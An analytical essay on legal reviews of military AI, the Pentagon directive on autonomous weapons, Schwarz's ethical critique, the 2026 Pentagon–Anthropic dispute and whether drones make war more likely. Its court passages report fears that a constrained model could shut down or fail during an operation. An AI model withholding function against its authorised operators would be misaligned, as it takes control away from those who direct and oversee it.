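Despite these difficulties, reviews have a great advantage over trials and compensation claims, which come after somebody has been killed. A review can keep a weapon out of use, or limit it to places where it works, before it harms anyone. In peacetime, the lawyers may also have months to consider a system, without a commander warning them that soldiers will die if they delay.

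Buchan sees reviews partly as a way to inform commanders, which could also affect who is to blame later. Suppose a review warns that the tool is unreliable with images more than a week old, and a commander who has read the warning orders a strike based on an image from last year. The commander could not plausibly claim not to have known the risk. This might not prove intent, but it would make it much harder to blame the deaths on an unforeseeable technical error.

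Outsiders have difficulty establishing how often reviews achieve any of this, because states tend to conduct them in secret and keep the results confidential for national security reasons. Some states have begun to describe their procedures, and France has suggested that states exchange information about them. But Article 36 does not create an outside body to check the reviews. The official who reviews a weapon may belong to the same ministry that wants to buy it, and the public would not normally learn if the official objected.

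### Bringing the review into development

Wood and Hamilton want reviews to start earlier and continue as engineers build the system. They propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to advise on request. A review that begins when a weapon is almost ready may find a fault that developers have already built into several later versions. An adviser present from the start could have pointed out the fault when it was easy to fix. For example, the adviser could have told the makers of the target-ranking tool to display the date of every image, which would be a small change during design.

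Wood and Hamilton present this proposal as a way to speed up reviews without adding oversight. That should appeal to companies, but it is also the proposal's main weakness, because a company that can decide when to ask for advice can avoid asking about its product's most doubtful feature. The advisers may also become reluctant to find fault with a product they helped shape. The proposal would be safer if different lawyers conducted the final review and could read all the advice the company received, including the advice it rejected.

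A related idea is to make systems "lawful by design" by building legal limits into the software. The target-ranking tool could exclude any building on a register of hospitals and schools, withhold a recommendation when its images are too old, and record the evidence behind each entry. These limits would work even when an officer was tired or in a hurry, but they would depend on the quality of the data. A register as out of date as the target database would not have protected the school in Minab.

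Other legal rules are much harder to turn into code. To filter out disproportionate strikes, a programmer would have to decide how many civilian deaths are excessive for each type of target. IHL contains no such numbers, because the answer depends on the military advantage of the particular attack. If the company chose the numbers, its employees would make a judgement that the law assigns to those who plan and decide on attacks, and the software would repeat it in thousands of strikes. The phrase "lawful by design" could also encourage officers to think that someone else had already checked each target.

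Companies have an interest in declaring their products lawful. Buchan quotes ICRC guidance that a state buying a weapon should not rely on the seller's opinion of its legality, and the lawyer Justin McClelland's warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about accuracy and legality. States still need the companies' help, because company engineers often know the system best. It would be sensible for the company to supply the test data and access to the software, and for the state to run its own tests and decide what the law allows.

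### The American rules

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its system is more elaborate than those of many states that are. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three processes. The first is a law-of-war review, which considers whether forces could use a weapon lawfully. American policy has required this review since 1974, and it now comes under Directive 5000.01. The second is test and evaluation, which establishes what the weapon can do. The third applies specifically to autonomy and comes under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012.

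Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a human operator supervises and can stop, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Exemptions cover some defensive systems that attack equipment instead of people. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make, and a working group to help them through it. Breaking Defense found that the revision imposed no major new limits.

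The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive sets out how officials can approve an autonomous weapon, which has no human in the loop in the usual sense. It was therefore misleading for a Pentagon official to tell NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version, which did not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop".

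The directive also has gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in drone strikes, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. The target-ranking tool would probably fall outside the senior review if the army bought it as separate software, because it does not fire weapons or select targets without a person's approval.

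In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In late July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still listed a revision among the changes people were calling for.

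The memorandum could push the revision in either direction, because it tells agencies both to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable. The White House also wants contracts or other measures to prevent any company from materially modifying, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system the armed forces depend on. The purpose is to stop suppliers from cutting off or weakening the military's tools, but the provision would also give reviewers notice of each important update, which could make it easier to review software that changes often. The memorandum's paragraph on accountability is mostly about free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, and does not mention deaths in war.

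In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn part of the directive into law. The bill would also require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and would set up a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. These records would give reviewers evidence from real operations, which is what they most lack when deciding whether to approve an update. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon office that would test the weapons in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

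Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have little use for a drone that might attack their own side. But reliability does not make a weapon less likely to be used, and may make it more likely.

### Questions outside the review

Suppose the target-ranking tool is accurate in the districts for which the reviewer approved it, officers have time to check its suggestions, and the army observes all the conditions. Before it had the tool, the army found enough targets for ten strikes a day, each expected to kill one civilian on average. With the tool, it finds enough for a hundred. If the new strikes are like the old ones, expected civilian deaths rise from ten a day to a hundred, although every strike may be lawful. IHL requires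 each attack to be proportionate, but no rule sets a limit for the campaign as a whole.

The total might not rise as much as this. The army could run out of good targets, or the war might end sooner, or precise strikes might replace the shelling of whole districts. A government would have to examine these possibilities to know whether the tool would save lives, but the reviewer has no duty to do so. Buchan states that Article 36 requires only a legal assessment, not an ethical, policy or economic one. Yet governments often buy such tools for their effect on the number of strikes. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October that AI was sharply increasing the pace of operations and shortening the time between finding a target and striking it.

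A normal review also ignores how rivals will respond. If a neighbouring country fears that the tool could find all its missile launchers within hours, it may buy a similar system, hide its launchers among civilians or decide to fire them earlier in a crisis. None of this would make the tool unlawful. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which Buchan quotes, expresses the hope that Article 36 will restrain "abuses resulting from the arms race". The article can do that by keeping out unlawful weapons, but it doesn't prevent two states from racing to build lawful ones.

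Third, a legal review leaves out whether the tool makes war easier to start. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that once AI takes people out of the kill chain it becomes easier to kill, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". He offered no evidence for this prediction. But if it is right, a review that assumes a war is already under way and examines how forces will fight it would miss the most serious consequence.

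Article 36 does refer to all the international law that applies to the state, so a reviewer could perhaps consider some of these matters after all. Read literally, for example, the article covers the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, because using the tool in a war of aggression would be illegal. But that is equally true of rifles and army boots, so the reviewer would learn nothing about this particular tool.

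The Charter would matter more if illegal force were part of a system's expected use. For example, the army might connect the target-ranking tool to missiles and set it to strike a neighbour's launchers whenever it predicts an attack within the next year. Some states extend the right of self-defence to imminent attacks, but few would accept a strike based on a forecast for the next year. A reviewer could then object that the system was designed to break the Charter. There is little sign that reviewers consider such cases. Buchan includes human rights law and environmental law among the rules they must apply, but does not discuss the law on the resort to force.

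The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons is a partial precedent for taking escalation into account. The court considered an argument that the high probability of escalation made a proportionate nuclear response in self-defence impossible. It did not find this argument decisive, but said that states must bear in mind the nature of nuclear weapons and the profound risks associated with them. So the risks that come with a type of weapon can be relevant to whether a state may lawfully use it in self-defence. But the court was discussing weapons that could destroy whole cities, and applying its reasoning to software that helps an officer choose a building to strike would be a considerable step.

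Reviewers could also draw on human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must always consider the right to life when they develop or acquire weapons. A reviewer who followed this might ask how many people the tool was likely to kill over a whole war. But the committee's interpretations are not binding, and governments disagree about how far human rights law applies to fighting abroad. The right to privacy may affect the target-ranking tool more immediately, because the tool depends on phone records from many people who are not suspected of anything. Buchan thinks reviewers should consider whether mass surveillance is necessary and how to limit it. Such limits could reduce the data going into the tool, but they would not limit the number of strikes.

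The last candidate is the Martens Clause, which appears in the protocol and earlier treaties. In cases the treaties do not cover, it keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers believe a weapon can be unlawful simply because it violates these principles. A reviewer who agreed could reject a machine that decides whom to kill. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this view and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

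Article 36 concerns whether using a weapon would be prohibited. International law prohibits aggression, but it does not generally prohibit a state from acquiring something that makes aggression more tempting or lawful killing quicker, so even a very thorough reviewer has no general rule to apply to those effects.

States can assess more than the treaty requires. Some already assess weapons against possible future laws, probably to avoid spending money on something a treaty may later ban, and Directive 3000.09 makes approval depend on policy as well as law. A defence ministry could also require an estimate of how many additional strikes a tool would make possible and how a rival would react to it. Military planners, intelligence analysts and people who know the rival government would need to produce that estimate, not lawyers.

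## The argument that legal compliance is the wrong question

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks people should ask whether a tool will lead to more violence before they ask whether it is lawful. In a September 2026 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, she argues that people who debate military AI have concentrated on making weapons lawful and lost their understanding of what it means to use them ethically.

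### Schwarz's argument in steps

Schwarz does not set out her argument as a list, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An act can be lawful and still be unethical.
2. Most work on "responsible AI" concentrates on whether a system meets the requirements of IHL and other legal and technical standards.
3. Responsibility is a relation between people. Those who use force must answer to everyone it affects, and must regard them as human beings instead of data.
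4. AI increases the speed and scale of killing, which leaves people too little room to deliberate about what they owe to others.
5. So instead of asking how to make instruments of violence comply with the law, people should ask whether their present conduct is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

Schwarz explains the reasoning about speed and scale more fully in her 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics*. She argues that armies increasingly treat ethics as a calculation, for example of the percentage of civilians that a strike might harm. In her view, this makes objects of both the person under attack, who becomes a set of data points, and the officer, who becomes part of the process that does the calculation. She wants those who decide to kill to feel the weight of the decision and to accept that no procedure will relieve them of it.

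If the first four steps are true, complying with the law is not enough. But it does not follow that people should ask about future violence first. To reach that conclusion, Schwarz also needs to show that people who bring a technology into use are responsible for the violence it foreseeably leads to, even if other people commit it lawfully. Others defended versions of this idea long before anyone worried about military AI.

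### Weber, Jonas and Moyn

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber contrasted two kinds of ethics. People who follow an ethic of conviction do what they believe is right and leave the outcome to God. People who follow an ethic of responsibility accept that they must answer for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, including those that result from other people's ordinary failings. Under the second ethic, a minister who buys a target-ranking tool cannot defend the purchase by saying that lawyers approved it if anyone could have foreseen that tired officers would accept whatever targets it listed.

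But Weber also thought that a politician who refuses to resist evil by force shares the responsibility when evil wins. His ethic therefore requires the minister to consider what might happen without the tool as well as with it.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology creates new duties because it can affect the whole planet and people not yet born. Earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on people nearby and the near future, because human actions seldom had effects beyond them. Jonas thought the makers and users of modern technology had a duty to find out about its distant effects. When humanity's survival was at stake and forecasts were uncertain, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast than the good one.

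This rule might apply to AI that advises a president on launching nuclear weapons, but it is hard to extend to software that finds trucks. The rule is also unclear when refusing a technology is predicted to have bad results too.

Schwarz's preference for a different question suggests that work on making war lawful could even do harm. Samuel Moyn, a historian and legal scholar, argued this in *Humane* (2021). He argues that after the scandals over torture at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo, American critics of the "war on terror" concentrated on how the United States was fighting and largely stopped asking whether it should be fighting at all. President Obama banned torture and tightened the rules for drone strikes. Moyn says this made the war easier for Americans to accept, and so easier to continue indefinitely. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and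 Yemen under Obama, most of them by drones, against 57 under George W. Bush.

Moyn draws on Leo Tolstoy for the worry behind his argument. In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei complains that chivalrous rules hide the horror of war, and that without them people would fight only when the cause was worth dying for.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt, who reviewed *Humane* for the website Just Security in 2021, did not accept that humane rules prolong wars. His doubt is reasonable, because brutal wars can also be very long. Syria's lasted more than thirteen years despite barrel bombs and nerve gas. The American public also had other reasons to tolerate a long war. The United States ended conscription in 1973, few Americans died in drone campaigns, and Congress never repealed the authorisation to use force that it passed in 2001. Moyn shows that a war can become both cleaner and longer, but not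 that it became longer because it was cleaner. He does not want crueller wars, but he wants people who work to make war humane to put as much effort into ending it.

Moyn's account applies to military AI if people come to believe that AI makes war clean. Schwarz describes a panel at a 2024 AI trade show in Washington whose members predicted that future wars would be devastating but, thanks to AI, also precise and humane. So far the public has had little reason to think so. The war in Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab drew worldwide protest, and Moyn's mechanism works only when voters can ignore a war.

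### The only standard that rivals share

Almost everyone accepts that lawful acts can be wrong. IHL allows a soldier in an illegal invasion to kill enemy soldiers on the same terms as it allows a soldier defending their country to do so, but most of us think the invader does wrong.

A better objection is that law is the only standard rival states share. Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and no ethical code is nearly as widely accepted. If each army judged itself by its own ethics, it would probably find itself justified, and its prisoners' safety would depend on those ethics.

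That is a strong reason to treat the law as a minimum that no army may go below, whatever its moral opinions, but it gives armies little reason to stop at the minimum. Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. IHL does not demand that much, and the United States did not need any rival to agree before adopting the policy.

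Besides, states change the law when enough people come to think a lawful practice is wrong. Armies had lawfully used anti-personnel mines for decades before campaigners persuaded most governments to ban them in a 1997 treaty. Rivals also seem to share less law than the objection assumes. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it.

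### Whether compliance is only technical

Schwarz gives no count to support her claim that work on responsible AI mostly concerns compliance, but it fits well with an American example in which responsible use came close to meaning lawful use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum with a section on clarifying "Responsible AI". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the section's title rejected "Utopian Idealism", and Hegseth used the section to require that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

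Lawyers can object that complying with IHL itself requires judgement, since the proportionality rule has no formula. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that IHL presupposes capacities for judgement that current AI systems lack. If so, an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds because the queue is long may not have complied with the law, and the remedy would be stricter compliance.

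Schwarz agrees about the law's purpose. In the 2025 essay she writes that nobody intended IHL, or the older just war tradition, as a checklist. She objects to what institutions do with rules, and quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's observation that people get used to having rules more than to their content. Filler similarly distinguishes procedural correctness from "responsibility of conscience".

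The lawyers' objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks legal compliance is mechanical by nature, and armies could partly answer Schwarz's complaint by taking the law more seriously. Chateigner proposes that they name the people accountable for each part of a system, test the system on benchmarks its developers have not seen, and set stricter conditions for riskier uses. Chateigner also proposes a common NATO standard for evaluation. From an analysis of eight cases between 1988 and 2025, Chateigner concludes that each safeguard addresses a kind of failure that has happened, and that none is enough by itself.

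But even a commander who judges every attack conscientiously has no duty under IHL to ask whether there should be so many.

### People as data and decisions at speed

In the 2026 essay, Schwarz traces "responsibility" to the Latin *re* (again) and *spondere* (to pledge), and takes being responsible to mean owing somebody an answer. The etymology cannot prove that anyone has a duty, but the idea is plausible without it. In the earlier essay, she adds that a system that identifies a person as a target turns that person into an object, and that dehumanisation has often weakened moral restraint. Moffett also fears that AI will reduce civilians to data points.

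Armies did this to people long before AI. An artillery officer in 1916, for example, fired at map coordinates. Seeing the victims does not guarantee restraint, either. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at close range. Data can even protect people, as when a commander calls off a strike because phone records show that a family is at home. So Schwarz's view of responsibility supports a duty to investigate deaths and answer to the relatives better than it supports an objection to data as such.

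Schwarz's claim about speed goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* cites his 1960 warning that machines and people work on such different time scales that replacing human decisions with computation in war could easily end in disaster.

Schwarz goes further and calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation", which is too strong. A navy can deliberate for months about when its missile defences may fire, even though nobody has time to deliberate in the seconds before they do. Software that sorts images in minutes could also leave officers more time for the difficult cases, but only if commanders choose to use the time that way. In the opening strikes on Iran, the United States evidently spent much of the time Maven saved on finding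 more targets.

### Asking both questions

The simplest objection to Schwarz's conclusion is that governments can ask both questions. A ministry can estimate whether a tool will lead to more violence, and its lawyers can still review the tool for legal compliance.

Dropping the legal question would be dangerous. Francis Lieber, who drafted the Union army's rules for the American Civil War, wrote that "sharp wars are brief". An official who cared only about the total amount of violence could use this idea to justify destroying a city to end a war sooner. Defenders of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima have argued this way since 1945. A legal ban on attacking civilians forbids such an attack without anyone having to work out whether it would really shorten the war.

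The order of the questions still matters when the answers differ. If a tool is lawful but will probably make a region more violent, a government that tests only for legality will buy it. Timing also matters, because a ministry that has spent five years and a billion dollars on a system will be reluctant to conclude that it should never have started.

Schwarz's question is harder to answer than the legal one. "More violent" could refer to the number of wars or the number of deaths, and it is unclear how many years ahead to look. Answering it also requires a forecast, which is awkward for Schwarz because she criticises armies and philosophers for reasoning in probabilities. She could reasonably reply that a forecast may inform a judgement without replacing it, but that gives calculation a larger place in ethics than she seemed willing to allow in 2025.

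Critics can also object that the question gives a commander no rule to act on. A lieutenant who has just found a rocket launcher cannot work out whether destroying it will lead to a more violent future, but IHL sets out what to check before firing. The question makes more sense for ministers, senior officers and company executives, who decide what to build and how fast a campaign should go.

Schwarz recommends habits instead of a rule for people in the fighting. They should learn to think of the figures on their screens as human beings and take a "maximally restrictive" view of the use of violence. IHL leaves room for this because it permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, so a commander can let a tired enemy platoon go home. But a restrictive attitude does not settle how much danger the lieutenant should accept for a town that the launcher is shelling, and the law is the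 better guide for that decision.

### Whether refusing AI would invite attack

One argument for military AI is that if a country gives it up and its rival does not, the rival may be more tempted to attack. Schwarz reports a version of this argument from the Washington panel, whose members seemed to suggest that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones. She dismisses it as incoherent, and she told Computer Weekly that the ethical justifications for military AI do not hold up.

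She dismisses the deterrence argument too quickly. An attacker who expects to lose has a reason not to attack, and, as Weber said, a government that disarmed and was then invaded would share some responsibility for the result. But the argument's conclusion may still be false for a particular system. A tool that strengthens a country's defences might prevent a war, while one that lets the country destroy a neighbour's missiles in an hour might provoke one.

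People who make this argument, however, accept Schwarz's question and answer it by claiming that doing without AI would lead to more violence. That claim does not involve legal compliance. A government that relies on the claim should give the public some evidence about how rivals would respond.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, one of its suppliers, accept that lawful use is enough. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's language model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had asked the company in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California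 found that Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company that worked for the military could do business with Anthropic.

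Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had explained the two restrictions to the Pentagon by email. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake might have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might combine lawfully purchased records on millions of people, which no staff of analysts could do. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

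Hegseth's main argument was that no supplier would hold a veto over the military, though he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable. Officials also worried that Claude might fail them during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

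Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but argues that a supplier of vital software creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon is right that an elected government should decide how a country fights. Nobody elected a company's owners, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. But this argument supports limits set by Congress at least as well as it supports having no limits beyond existing law. It also does not oblige a company to sell everything that is legal to use.

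"All lawful uses" could also include letting Claude choose whom to kill, because the Pentagon's own directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The Pentagon might answer that this use would break IHL if Claude cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so the word "lawful" already excludes what Anthropic fears. That is fair in principle, but in practice the Pentagon would decide for itself whether Claude was reliable enough, usually in secret and against the advice of the company that trained it.

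The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who could set a limit. A statement of intent does not bind the next defence secretary, but a contract might.

Anthropic treated the law as insufficient, but it was not asking Schwarz's question. Its objection to autonomous weapons would disappear once Claude became reliable enough. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and the United States used Claude within Maven to speed up targeting during the war with Iran. Someone worried about a more violent future might care more about this faster targeting than about a ban on something the Pentagon said it had no plans to do.

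The refusal also may not have made any attack less likely. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the military was transferring its classified work to other models. Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience" belongs to Weber's ethic of conviction, although his warnings about reliability concerned consequences. Under Weber's ethic of responsibility, the company would also have to consider whether its replacement would be more careful.

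### What the courts decided

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the labels in two courts. The courts had to decide whether the government could treat a supplier this way, not whether Claude should select targets.

The federal court in San Francisco provisionally ruled for Anthropic in March. According to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the judge noted that the government had never before applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also held that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a system.

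Lin found the evidence of danger weak. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic had no means to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers tested every new version before use. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

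The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dealt with the other law. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

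On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail. The law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority decided that the law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

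The results conflict less than they appear to, because the two laws define the risk differently, and the majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. Lin also considered the version of Claude already installed, which Anthropic could not change, while the majority considered future versions, whose behaviour Anthropic would shape in training. Testing each new version might have addressed the concern about future versions, but the majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead. The courts do disagree on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, whereas the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

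The standard of lawful use was supposed to be clear, but it led to a dispute in which federal judges disagreed about whether the government itself had acted lawfully. Although the law can still be a useful standard for war, a promise to stay within it is only as definite as the process for deciding what the law is, and most military decisions never reach a judge.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage and did not cover a company that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat.

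Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and said the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Catholic theologians also supported the request, arguing that the company's position conforms with Church teaching.

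The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the label under the 2018 law remains in force, and other AI companies have a commercial reason to accept "all lawful uses", whatever they think of those uses.

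## How military AI could make war more likely or more violent

Schwarz's "more violent future" could mean that wars start more often, that they escalate (spread or become more intense) once begun, or that more people are killed in total. These don't have to happen together. A government with armed drones might order ten small raids where it would once have ordered none, and kill fewer people in all ten than one invasion would have. Another government might fight no more wars than before but kill many more people in each.

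People who worry about military AI usually point to one or more of six causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Proposed cause | What it would mainly increase | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Less risk to one's own soldiers | How often states use force | Real cases with armed drones, plus surveys and experiments |
| More targets found per day | Deaths | Strike counts from Somalia and Iran, though AI's share is unclear |
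| Shorter decision time | Escalation | Mostly reasoning, with some near misses from before AI |
| Misread signals and interacting automated systems | Escalation and accidental war | Fatal errors with older systems, none of which started a war |
| Arms racing | Preparations for war, and perhaps wars | Real spending, but disputed statistics on whether arms races lead to war |
| Firms that profit from use | Pressure to use weapons and keep using them | Lobbying and battlefield testing, but no known war that resulted |

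### Less risk to one's own soldiers

A leader deciding whether to attack weighs the possible gains against the possible losses, and voters usually care most about the deaths of their own soldiers. If machines replace those soldiers, more disputes may seem worth fighting over. Armed drones are the closest historical test of this idea, because they keep the crew out of danger even when a person flies them.

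*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Low risk to a country's own forces can also weaken political checks on a war. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could keep bombing Libya without congressional approval, partly because American forces there were in little danger.

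But drones may also make a crisis less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

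Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer, gives two reasons why leaders show restraint when they lose only a machine. They feel less need to weaken the enemy's forces, and they are less angry. His experiments, in which security professionals responded to the loss of a crewed or uncrewed American aircraft, supported this explanation.

In a survey for Lin-Greenberg's later book, however, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an unmanned aircraft than an equally threatening crewed one, according to a review by Alnajar. Alnajar sums up the book's thesis as "more but milder conflicts", but objects that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether total violence rises or falls.

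Whether drones make war more likely depends on how many crises occur and how likely each is to become a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has ten crises in a decade, each with a 10% chance of becoming a war, so the expected number of wars is one. If drones double the number of crises but cut the chance of war to 4%, the expected number of wars falls to 0.8. If they triple the number of crises with the same 4% chance, it rises to 1.2. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to know which case is closer to reality.

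The restraint that follows the loss of a drone may not extend to how leaders use drones. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg accepts that cheap, safe attacks create a "moral hazard" for leaders, and leaves open what effect greater autonomy would have.

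Drones may do more harm in civil wars. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025) that cheap commercial drones make rebellion more feasible by giving rebels some of the airpower that only governments used to have. Foreign governments can also intervene without risking troops. In Sudan, for example, Iran supplied drones to the army while the United Arab Emirates supplied them to the army's opponents. When both sides can watch the battlefield constantly, neither can easily surprise the other, so the war drags on. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that launched drone attacks rose from six to 91.

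Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as Azerbaijan's devastating use of drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. They rely on individual cases instead of a systematic comparison of wars with and without drones, and the effects of drones are hard to separate from those of the foreign backing that often came with them. A longer war is also not always the worse outcome, since drones helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army.

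The evidence on terrorism is more favourable to drones. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* links armed drone programmes with less terrorism across 18 countries between 2001 and 2019. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, the researchers compared terrorist attacks and the resulting deaths in the years before and after each country acquired armed drones. Governments may have stepped up other counterterrorism measures at the same time, but the result is evidence against the view that drones generally provoke more attacks than they prevent.

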